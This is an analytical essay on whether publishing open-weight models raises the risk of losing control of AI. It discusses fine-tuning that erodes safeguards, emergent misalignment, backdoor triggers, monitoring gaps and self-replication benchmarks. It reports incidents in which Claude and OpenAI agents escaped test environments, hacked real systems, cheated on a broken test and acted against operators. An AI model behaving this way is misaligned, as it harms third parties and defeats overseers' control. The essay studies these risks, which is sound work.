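Greenblatt does not directly compare his two main numbers, a 20% expected share of people killed by AI and 100,000 deaths from a year of misuse. In a population of 8.2 billion, the first is 1.64 billion expected deaths, and the second is about 0.006% of that, or one part in 16,400. A year of open releases would therefore prevent about as many deaths as it caused through misuse if it lowered the expected share of people killed from 20% to 19.9988%. If it raised the share to 20.0012%, the total deaths it caused would be about double those from misuse alone.

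The table repeats the calculation for people who think AI less dangerous, and for Righetti's figure of 12,000 extra deaths a year.

| Expected deaths from AI, as a share of humanity | Relative change that offsets 100,000 deaths | Relative change that offsets 12,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.006% | 0.0007% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.015% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.15% |

In the first row, it hardly matters whether the bioweapons estimate is eight times too high, because almost any effect on takeover risk would be larger than the misuse deaths. The conclusion therefore depends on whether openness makes takeover more or less likely. Nobody has measured this, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because the takeover risk is itself a guess and the change that matters is one part in 16,400 of it.

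Suppose that releasing weights enables outside safety research that reduces expected deaths from AI by 0.1%, saving 1.64 million people. The releases also help careless developers, which increases expected deaths by nearly as much. In that case, the net number of lives saved exceeds the deaths from misuse only if the harmful effect is at least 6% smaller than the helpful one. Greenblatt believes the helpful effect is larger, but there is no evidence precise enough to establish a difference that small.

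The misuse deaths might also affect the takeover risk. One reader suggested that pandemics make societies more reactive and worse at making decisions, so a wave of attacks could come at a very bad time. Attacks could also make people take AI more seriously, the kind of awareness Greenblatt hopes for.

Someone who thought that openness slightly increased takeover risk could just as well use the same numbers to oppose publishing even a model with no knowledge of biology. And if AI were expected to kill only 0.1% of people, a year of releases would have to cut that risk by 1.2% to offset 100,000 deaths, which is a large reduction to expect from them. Greenblatt accepts this point, and says that the releases would probably not be worth those deaths if he expected the world to handle future risks reasonably well.

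### Safety research that needs the weights

Of Greenblatt's two arguments for a helpful effect, the one about research is better developed. With the weights, outsiders can fine-tune a model however they like, work with a version that does not refuse requests, and study its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

*Open source AI has been vital for alignment* (2023) makes this case by imagining that developers had stopped publishing large language models in 2019. Researchers would have had BERT, an early Google model, but not GPT-2 or Llama. It argues that they would have lost almost all the recent work on how language models represent ideas internally, and many experiments in training models on human feedback. At the time, even the largest companies probably had no more than 50 people each on interpretability and alignment, and those teams tended to pursue similar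 projects. Academics and hobbyists were far more numerous and tried a wider range of ideas.

The essay also gives a reason to expect that releasing weights helps alignment research more than it helps capabilities. Companies have money to train their own models, and developers can build most AI products through an API. Alignment researchers usually need access to a model's internals, which an API does not provide.

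This argument addresses the direction of the effect, which the break-even calculation cannot determine. But it dates from 2023, when the author thought no language model could threaten human survival, and it assumes that open models stay well behind closed ones. The author would change position if open models became the most advanced, or if people released agents that could escape their users and survive on the internet. The second condition is close to Greenblatt's threshold of autonomous replication.

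Tse and colleagues add that outsiders with the weights can check a developer's claims about capabilities and safety. This benefit applies particularly to the most capable models, which much other research may not need. One commenter on Greenblatt's post found little sign that safety researchers had used the weights of DeepSeek's large V3 and R1 models. The researchers mostly worked with models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. If so, a developer could publish small models, withhold the largest, and keep most of the research benefit. Small models would also become dangerous later than large ones, and removing biology from their training data would drive away fewer customers. Another commenter replied that people did use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and would increasingly use bigger ones.

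Better access to closed models could provide much of the same benefit. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes "white-box" access, in which evaluators can inspect a model's activations and fine-tune it using their own methods. They can do this through a special API or on the company's premises, so the company keeps control of the weights. An evaluator might be able to reconstruct parts of the model from what this access reveals, so companies would need technical and legal safeguards.

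Greenblatt agrees that such access would substantially reduce the benefits of open weights. But most outside evaluators still do not have it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), they can typically send a model questions and read its answers, but cannot examine its internal workings. Even a generous scheme would probably admit a few hundred approved researchers, rather than the thousands of students and hobbyists the 2023 essay describes, and a company could turn away its critics. This reply is therefore a better argument for demanding that companies open their models to researchers than for withholding weights while they refuse.

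### Many systems as protection against one

A second loss-of-control argument for open weights is that if only a few companies have advanced AI and one of their systems escapes, nobody else may have anything capable of resisting it. If many organisations run systems of similar ability, they can detect the escaped system, defend against it and compete with it for resources.

The Microsoft letter makes a version of this argument when it calls a small number of closed models "single points of failure" that could fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Most of the signatories are businesses that would gain from cheap, capable models. *Open source AI has been vital for alignment* is motivated instead by distrust of any plan in which one company builds an AI that controls everything. It argues that such a plan would work only if the company were extremely competent and gave the system values that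 were good for everyone. It favours a world of many competing systems, but says this is likely only if AI improves gradually enough that nobody gains a decisive lead.

The investigation of the July hack by OpenAI's agents provides some support for this argument, because an open model from another company helped people understand an attack by a closed system. Hugging Face used the open model, GLM-5.2, after closed models refused. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers, gave it more than 17,000 logged events, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

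But Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to read logs after the attack, not to stop the intruder during it. A closed model that accepted requests from verified security teams could have done this too, though Hugging Face would have had to send sensitive data outside the company. The company itself wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

Copies of an open model are less independent than they look because they share the original's flaws, including any hidden goal. This kind of protection requires several developers to train separate models, which closed companies can also do. Open models are also some months behind the best closed models, so they might have to be used against a more capable system.

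In a statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei disputed the letter's assumption about defence. He does not want to ban open weights, but thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. In biology, an attacker with a capable model might quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. He wants mandatory testing before release to settle such questions. Testing could show what a model can do, but not whether a world with many such models would be safer.

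The thread *Some thoughts on open-source AI* supports openness without relying on the many-systems argument. Its author doubts that an escaped open model would gain much power by spreading across the internet, and worries more about AI systems inside influential institutions. Ideally, the author thought, open models would trail the leading models by a year or two, giving the world time to prepare. The gap is now a few months, which makes the thread's fallback proposal more relevant. Under that proposal, if open models were close to catching up, developers would have to wait a fixed period before publishing weights, while defenders used the model, perhaps through an API.

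### Faster progress in capabilities

Open weights also help people make AI more capable. Greenblatt thinks this effect is probably harmful, though he notes that free models might slow the biggest companies by reducing their revenue.

Import AI (2026) describes PostTrainBench, a benchmark of how well AI systems can improve an open-weight model. Locus, a research system from the startup Intology, scored 44.7% using Claude Opus 5, which scored 34.1% without Locus. With more computing power, Locus trained versions of the small Qwen3-1.7B model that outperformed the version its human developers had released. In this case, open-weight models were used to automate AI research, an ability that Greenblatt would treat as a reason to stop publishing weights.

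Researchers could run this experiment on models far too weak to help anyone make a weapon, so withholding dangerous models would not prevent it. The same is true of much safety research on small models. Greenblatt's argument depends on the additional research that a highly capable open model makes possible, and nobody has published figures on how much of that research concerns safety and how much concerns capabilities.

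### People who did not agree to the risk

A pandemic would kill people who had no part in the decision to release a model and might have opposed it. Averaged over everyone alive, 100,000 deaths a year gives each person a 1-in-82,000 chance of dying each year. Many people would refuse to let a company impose that risk on them for research whose benefit it could not demonstrate.

Withholding the weights also raises the problem of consent, because the same people would die in a takeover and nobody asked them about that either. But common moral views treat causing a death as worse than failing to prevent one. They also give more weight to a harm with a known mechanism than to a benefit that depends on a long chain of guesses.

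Greenblatt partly accepts the objection. He says it would be "a unilateral and aggressive action" for a company to release a model that had a reasonable chance of being this dangerous, unless an impartial and legitimate body made the decision. His example is a well-informed, representative citizens' assembly. He does not say which country's citizens should sit on it, and a pandemic would also kill people in countries not represented on the assembly.

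## Whether releasing weights adds to the risk of losing control

The positions described so far differ on the factual question of whether releasing weights adds to the risk of losing control. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their risk list because they saw no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Barnett thinks that publishing a dangerous model could leave governments unable to stop it, and Greenblatt thinks that, up to a point, open weights make a takeover less likely. Nobody has measured the overall effect, but some evidence exists on the separate ways publication could change the risk.

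A fair test compares the risk when a developer publishes a model's weights with the risk when it keeps the same model on company servers and sells access. The model is equally capable in both cases on the day of release, so any difference in risk must come from what happens afterwards.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Most people who fine-tune a model want it to do some ordinary job better. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how this affects a model's safety training. They used Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through an API. One of their datasets was Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. GPT-4 graded the models' replies to 330 harmful requests. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the share of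 requests that drew a fully harmful reply from under 1% to about 16% for Llama, and from about 5% to about 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Some harmless fine-tuning examples weaken a model's safeguards far more than others. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, picked the 100 harmless examples that most resembled harmful ones in the model's internal calculations. After fine-tuning on those, Llama-2-7b-Chat complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with under 20% after fine-tuning on random examples. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), examples formatted as lists, bullet points or mathematics tend to do the most harm, and training a model to reason at length can weaken its safeguards even more. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that a filter for toxic content cannot catch such examples, because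 they contain nothing toxic. In autumn 2026, researchers were still trying to explain why safeguards erode this way (*When Safety Routing Breaks*, 2026; *Safety Offset Learning*, 2026).

These studies mostly measure refusals, which protect other people from the model's user. Loss of control depends more on whether the model respects the limits that its user and overseers set. If a bank fine-tunes a model on loan documents and the model will then explain how to pick a lock, the bank has a misuse problem, but the model may still stop when told to. It might even be easier to control, because it refuses less.

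### Fine-tuning that changes a model's goals

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) came closer to the question in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the training requests said that the flawed code was for a security class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

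The effect also occurred in an open-weight coding model from Alibaba, though more weakly. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced a much stronger effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They trained open-weight models from Alibaba, Google and Meta on bad medical, risky financial or reckless sports advice, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Even a model with half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, showed the effect.

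A company could do something similar by accident if it trained a model on its own old code, which probably contains security flaws. But that code would also contain plenty of good code, which might dilute the effect. The models in these experiments also mostly wrote alarming text, such as saying that AI should rule, which falls short of copying themselves to another server and resisting removal.

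This danger is not specific to open weights, since Betley and colleagues also produced it in GPT-4o through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. A company that hosts fine-tuned models can test each one for misalignment and withdraw those that fail. When weights are published, only the person who did the fine-tuning and anyone who downloads the result can test it. If they find misalignment, repairing it can take little data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) restored a model's good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples.

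Ordinary testing may not reveal that a model is misaligned. Betley and colleagues trained a model that was misaligned only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. Casper and colleagues point out that open models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, and that any participant could introduce hidden behaviour of this kind. Someone who downloads a later version may know nothing about who made the earlier ones.

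Filtering the training data, which AISI considers one of the two most important techniques for protecting open weights, also seems to work less well against loss of control than against misuse. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works for whole fields of knowledge, such as parts of biology, but does not durably fix simpler tendencies such as toxicity or refusal. A developer can leave out virology papers, but has no similar set of texts to remove that would reliably keep a model obedient.

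There is good evidence that fine-tuning can change a model's tendencies in ways nobody intended, but much less evidence that it makes models try to escape control.

### Watching and stopping the copies

Several incidents in 2026 show what a company can do while it still controls a model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products.

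Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some tests with internet access, one of which contained a fourth case. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further case as serious. These records came from Anthropic's own testing and training. The developer of an open-weight model could keep such records too, but it could not search those of the people who downloaded the model. Each of them holds any logs they keep, so nobody can search all the logs for a pattern.

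A company can also act on what it finds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models, which rationalized taking harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic announced changes within a month. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Either company could also give every customer a corrected model.

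Still, central control was slow. Anthropic did not find the fourth case, which dated from January 2026, until August. If an early version of a model had copied itself out in January, a seven-month delay would have given it a very long head start.

Once a model's weights are public, nobody can switch off every copy, but the operator of each copy can usually switch off that one. If a hospital's scheduling agent starts opening cloud accounts, the hospital can cancel them and shut down the server without the developer's help. The power to stop all copies matters mainly when the same flaw appears everywhere at once, when an operator does not notice the problem, or when an operator wants the model to act without human control.

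Developers can help operators who would not otherwise notice a loss of control. AISI considers it useful to release monitors with the weights to guard against accidents, because someone who wants a well-behaved agent has no reason to disable them. Tse and colleagues suggest watching the modified versions that people post publicly and studying how similar closed models are abused. Neither method would reveal a model that someone runs privately and never shares.

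### Operators who take fewer precautions

If thousands of organisations run a model, some will run it badly. Suppose one operator in a thousand gives an agent a payment card, a cloud account and unrestricted internet access, and then stops checking on it. With 20,000 operators, there would be 20 such agents, whereas there might be none if only the developer ran the model.

Closed models, like open ones, have many operators. Businesses build agents on Claude and GPT through an API and decide what those agents can access. A careless company can give either kind of model a payment card. The difference in risk therefore depends on how much the host of a closed model sees and whether it intervenes. No published survey compares the permissions people give open and closed models, so it is unclear whether operators of open models are less careful.

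The recent incidents suggest that experts can be careless too. AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in its hacking tests, which was its standard practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI has since dropped the practice. If a government institute that specialises in AI safety could make this mistake with a closed model, a small company could easily make it with an open one, and might not have anyone reading the transcripts.

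### The most capable systems are inside companies

The best argument that releasing weights adds little to the risk is that loss of control would most likely begin inside an AI company, the setting that the Singapore Consensus emphasised. A downloaded model on a rented server has far fewer opportunities to shape its successor or the systems that monitor it than one running inside the company.

Risk assessors have tended to look first at AI companies' internal use of their own models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents that these companies use internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, considers catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models unlikely compared with harm from use inside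 the company, at least for kinds of misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appear only in certain contexts.

The danger inside companies may also be growing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

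Publishing a model's weights adds the risk from downloaded copies to the risk from the company's internal use, even if the internal risk is ten times as large. The company has normally already used the model internally, and would have done so if it had kept the weights private, so the internal risk is the same either way. Comparing the sizes of the two risks can help a government decide where to send its inspectors, but it doesn't show whether release adds risk.

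Releasing the weights could also reproduce some of the internal risk at another company, if that company had a lot of computing power but a small safety team and downloaded the model to automate its own AI research.

### Flaws that outsiders find

Open weights let more people look for problems. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best then available. Outsiders who study a downloaded model also don't need anyone's permission to publish. By contrast, METR's researchers wrote their October 2026 review of Anthropic's report on misalignment under terms that let the company veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, but a less tolerant company could have.

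Ajeya Cotra argues that outside scientists struggle to take part in discussions about loss of control because companies know so much more than they do. She notes that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. More people with access to the weights could help find better methods.

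But Cotra's own proposal is for companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their evidence. Weights would supply only part of it, since they do not show what permissions a company gives its agents, how often it catches them misbehaving, or whether its staff respond. And in AISI's incident, outsiders found a serious problem in a closed model because they had been given access to it.

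Finding a flaw helps only if people correct it. Suppose outsiders would find a dangerous flaw within a year in 60% of open models, and a company would find it in only 30% of closed ones. If 40% of the use of an open model moves to the corrected version, discovery protects 24% of use on average (0.6 × 0.4). A closed model's host can correct the flaw for all use of the model, so discovery protects 30% on average. In this example, openness protects more use only if more than half of the open model's use moves to the corrected version. Other developers could also learn from a flaw found in an open model before they trained their next models, a benefit not included in this calculation.

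### Which safety arguments survive publication

A company can argue that a model will not escape control because it lacks the ability, because it lacks the inclination, or because someone would catch it. Anthropic makes all three arguments in its August report, but some become much weaker than others once anyone can download the weights.

| Reason for thinking the risk is low | What happens to it after publication |
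|---|---|
| The model is not capable enough | It still holds if fine-tuning and better tools do not add the missing ability |
| Tests and training history suggest that the model is not misaligned | It holds for the original version, but not necessarily for modified ones |
| Nobody has deliberately built a harmful goal into the model | Any downloader can now do so |
| Monitors, sandboxes and reviews of the model's code would stop it | It fails wherever the operator does not use them |
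| The company keeps the weights secure | It no longer applies |

An argument that loss of control is unlikely because the model lacks the ability still holds after the weights are released. If a model cannot keep a copy of itself running for a day, it cannot do so on a downloader's computer either. An argument that relies on the company's monitoring no longer holds, because people who download the model can run it without that monitoring.

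Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert* capabilities, which concerns what they could do without being caught. A model that can't rent a server without triggering a company's monitoring might still be able to rent one where there is no monitoring. A developer that wants to justify an open release by the model's limited ability therefore has to show that the model would fail at such tasks even without monitoring.

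It therefore matters a great deal which argument a claim of low risk mainly depends on. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

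This gives some support to Tse and colleagues. If the best closed models are safe in this respect mainly because their abilities are limited, that reason would also apply to an open model with the same limits. Losing the ability to monitor a model also matters little if monitoring does little for closed models. Given what models could do in mid-2026, the difference in risk between open and closed release may have been quite small.

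But the argument from ability weakens as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied on it, for the much less capable Claude Opus 4. When the argument no longer holds, the developer of a closed model can try to improve its monitoring, but the developer of an open model has no comparable option. Release therefore probably adds more to the risk of losing control as models become more capable, and evidence from weaker models will tend to understate this effect.

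### The wrong baseline for autonomy

Misuse assessments measure marginal risk against the help that people can already get, including from closed models.

The same reasoning can go badly wrong for loss of control. Suppose that a closed model does a million long jobs a year, and that in ten of them it starts hiding its actions from the people in charge. Its host notices and stops nine. An open model with the same abilities is then released, does another million such jobs a year and also starts ten such episodes, but its operators stop only five. The number of episodes that nobody stops rises from one a year to six, or to five if the open model takes over all of the closed model's work instead of adding to it. An assessor who compares only the models' abilities would find no difference and might put the marginal risk at zero.

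A closed model is therefore a poor baseline for autonomy to the extent that its host can shut it down. If the host's monitoring is as weak as METR suspects, the error from using this baseline is smaller. In the example, a host that stopped only five of the ten episodes would offer no more protection than the open model's operators, and it would not matter which model did a given job.

An equally capable *open* model, if one is already in circulation, is a better baseline. Using that baseline also brings back the excuse for later developers described in "We Have No Plan", that withholding one more model achieves very little.

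Releasing a model adds little for people who want to free an AI on purpose if an equally capable model is already available, since they can choose whichever model suits them best and train it to do what they want. The existing model has to match the new one in autonomy, though, and not only in hacking skill.

The argument is much weaker for accidents, because two models with equal abilities can have different hidden flaws. Suppose that each newly trained model has a 2% chance of a dangerous tendency that tests fail to reveal. With two such models in circulation, the chance that at least one has the flaw is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%, so the second model adds almost as much risk as the first. With five, the chance is 9.6%. This calculation assumes that the flaws are independent. Developers who use similar methods, or train on each other's outputs, may well produce the same flaw, in which case later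 models add less risk. The calculation also assumes that people use the new model, which they presumably would if it performed well.

Assessors of autonomy could therefore compare the risk of deliberate escape against that of the most capable open model already available, and check each new model separately for hidden tendencies.

### What would settle the question

Some developers both publish a model's weights and sell access to the model on their own servers, so researchers could compare the two settings directly. They could measure how often agents exceed their permissions, how long it takes someone to stop them, and how often nobody can. Developers would supply the data on hosted models, but data on downloaded copies would have to come from cloud companies and from operators who agreed to share their logs. Tse and colleagues would be right to leave out loss of control if equally demanding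 jobs led to the same rate of unstopped episodes in both settings, and wrong if the rate were clearly higher among downloaded copies.

The comparison would need a lot of data, because serious episodes are probably rare. If researchers saw none in three million independent jobs, they could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about one in a million. Also, volunteers who share their logs are probably more careful than average.

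An experiment could give a partial answer sooner. Researchers could recruit a few hundred companies, randomly assign each a hosted or a downloaded version of the same agent, and tell them that it might misbehave at some point in a harmless way. The agent would then open an extra server account without permission. Researchers could measure how much protection the host adds by comparing how long it took in each group for someone to notice and close the account. To test the effect of fine-tuning, they could train a popular open model on a hundred ordinary datasets and check whether the resulting versions ignore stop instructions more often than the original.

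Until someone collects such data, a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of low risk. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and counted several weeks of public use without a major incident as a sign of low risk. But an early version of the model had broken into a real system during a test in January, and Anthropic did not yet know about it at the time of the review.

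## What can be measured about autonomy before release

If the absence of reported incidents is weak evidence, developers have to test the model directly. Greenblatt would stop open releases once models can replicate autonomously or significantly speed up AI research, which requires a way to tell when a model can do either. Testers give models long tasks to complete without help, test the individual skills that self-replication would require, and measure how much AI research a model can do. Most of the detailed recent results are for closed models.

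### Long tasks without help

The best-known measure is the time horizon, from the research organisation METR. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people take. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50%. For example, an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours if it completes half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The same agent might complete 90% of the tasks that take ten minutes and 10% of those that take three working days.

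Ziegler, Barnes, Chan et al. (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the leading models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. That horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. More recent accounts give a shorter doubling time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, puts it at four months.

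METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, not how long it can act alone, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the whole result. An agent trying to keep itself running on rented servers would face messy problems, and people might be trying to shut it down, so its horizon probably overstates how well it would do. However, an agent that fails half the time may still be a risk if it can try again.

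The measure has also lagged behind the models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, but still described such capabilities as increasingly difficult to measure.

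METR has tested few open-weight models. It tested DeepSeek and Qwen models in the first half of 2025, gpt-oss-120b in August, and Kimi K2 Thinking in November. It first estimated Kimi's time horizon at about 54 minutes, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it added on the same day. The next nine models it listed, up to May 2026, were all closed. METR says its capacity is limited and it prioritizes tests that inform assessments of autonomy risk. Open models also take extra work, because METR has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and does not keep the private test tasks.

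Even a current score would need careful interpretation. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most for the leading models of the time, so solving one or two more could raise the time horizon considerably. It argues that the developers of Kimi or DeepSeek could get a much higher score by fine-tuning on similar tasks. That would make their models look more autonomous than they are in general. But a downloader could do the same fine-tuning, so a low score for the released version is not fully reassuring.

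Newer open models have done better on some long tasks than on others. GLM-5.3 outperformed every earlier open model on Irregular's multi-stage cyberattacks, but it almost always failed at tax work. *DAYJOB*, a benchmark from Surge AI, which sells training data, counts an attempt as a success only if it meets 95% of the grading criteria. GLM-5.3 passed 0.4% of attempts and Kimi K3 passed none, while the best closed model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8%. This strict threshold hides most differences between the weaker models, but the results suggest that skill at long hacking tasks does not carry over to office work. This matters for loss of control because an AI system that had to pay for its own servers might need to do ordinary paid work, unless it stole the money or the computing power.

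### The separate skills of self-replication

An early dispute about self-replication concerned open-weight models. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had started a separate working copy of itself in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in 90%. They concluded that both models had crossed a red line. A follow-up in 2025 reported the same ability in 11 of 32 AI systems.

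The disagreement was mostly about what the trials showed. The researchers had told the models to replicate and given them the software they needed to act. The weights were already on the machine, and nobody tried to stop the models. Starting a second copy of a program under those conditions is ordinary computer administration. The trials showed that models small enough for many organisations to run could start a copy of themselves without step-by-step help, but not that the copy could get onto someone else's machine, pay for its use, or survive an attempt to remove it.

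RepliBench, which AISI published in April 2025, tests these steps separately. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, getting a copy of the weights out, starting the copy on a new machine, and keeping it running. AISI counted a task as passed if a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed more than half the tasks in 15 of the 20 groups, but in only nine groups when AISI counted just the hardest versions. Models could rent a server from a cloud company but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that kept running.

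The best models' success rate on AISI's self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% by December 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. CMS's summary of the report, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), adds that AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

A 60% success rate on separate skills does not mean a 60% chance of replicating, because that chance depends more on the hardest step, and on what happens when the model fails at it, than on the average score. Suppose replication takes four steps, and a model succeeds at three of them 90% of the time but can keep a copy running only 10% of the time. With one try at each step, its chance of completing all four is about 7% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). If it can try the last step ten times, and the tries are independent, the chance rises to about 47%.

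These tests also need adjusting for open-weight models. A closed model would have to steal its own weights from a well-defended company, which may be the hardest step, but an open-weight model could download them. An assessor who gave an open-weight model a low overall score because it failed to steal weights would be scoring it on a task it doesn't need to do.

Running costs remain an obstacle. If a server large enough for a leading open model rents for $20 an hour, each copy would have to earn about $14,400 a month to cover the rent. A smaller model would be cheaper to run but probably worse at earning money.

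The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested open models on self-replication in its risk assessments. In its July 2025 results, most models stayed in the green zone for self-replication, but some reasoning models reached the yellow zone. None crossed the yellow line for uncontrolled AI research. These results are more than a year old and cover much weaker models than Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3.

### What has changed since February 2026

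In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet operate autonomously for sustained periods. Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, but often failed to recover from basic errors in longer tasks.

That judgement now looks partly out of date. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents finished, without human intervention, about a third of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents have also acted at length against their operators' wishes. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took sustained action against real people when it went beyond AISI's hacking tests. California is suing OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents got out of test environments.

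Another case shows how persistent a model can be. AISI once set up a hacking test incorrectly, which made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

The incidents show that some models can get past a boundary and keep working towards a goal for longer than the February judgement suggests. They don't show a model funding itself for weeks while people try to remove it, which is closer to what autonomous replication and adaptation requires. The Singapore Consensus says that agents can already earn cryptocurrency to fund their own operation, but so far this seems to be a separate ability, shown in projects where people wanted the agent to keep running.

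The best-documented incidents also involved closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Given how far open models trail closed ones, an open-weight model with similar persistence could plausibly appear within months, if it hasn't already. That estimate is inferred from general ability and hacking scores, so a developer would need to test for persistence directly.

### Speeding up AI research

Greenblatt's other threshold is a speed-up in algorithmic progress of perhaps 1.5 times. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) gives the most detailed public figures on how much research AI agents can do. OpenAI estimated how long a person would have taken to do real tasks that its researchers gave to agents.

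| Estimated human time | Finished without human intervention, March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If researchers had learned to keep the hardest tasks for themselves, the success rate would rise without any improvement in the agents.

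These figures cannot show whether OpenAI has reached a 1.5-fold speed-up, because the same success rate is consistent with a speed-up above or below that threshold, depending on how much time people spend checking the agents' work. Suppose agents take over 40% of a team's work. If the team spends no time on that share, it can finish the rest in 60% of the time and get about 1.67 times as much done (1 ÷ 0.6). If people spend a third of the time they save on checking, the gain falls to about 1.36 times.

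Even this calculation assumes that nothing else holds the research back. METR's Thomas Kwa has modelled such limits. If researchers spend half their time writing code and the other half is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can at most double their output. A team can also test more ideas without finding good ones more often. In September, an earlier instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) acknowledged that overall progress would probably not keep pace with measures such as code written or experiments run. People still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

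OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. This suggests that the agents are very useful, but people are not very good at judging this. When METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in May, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

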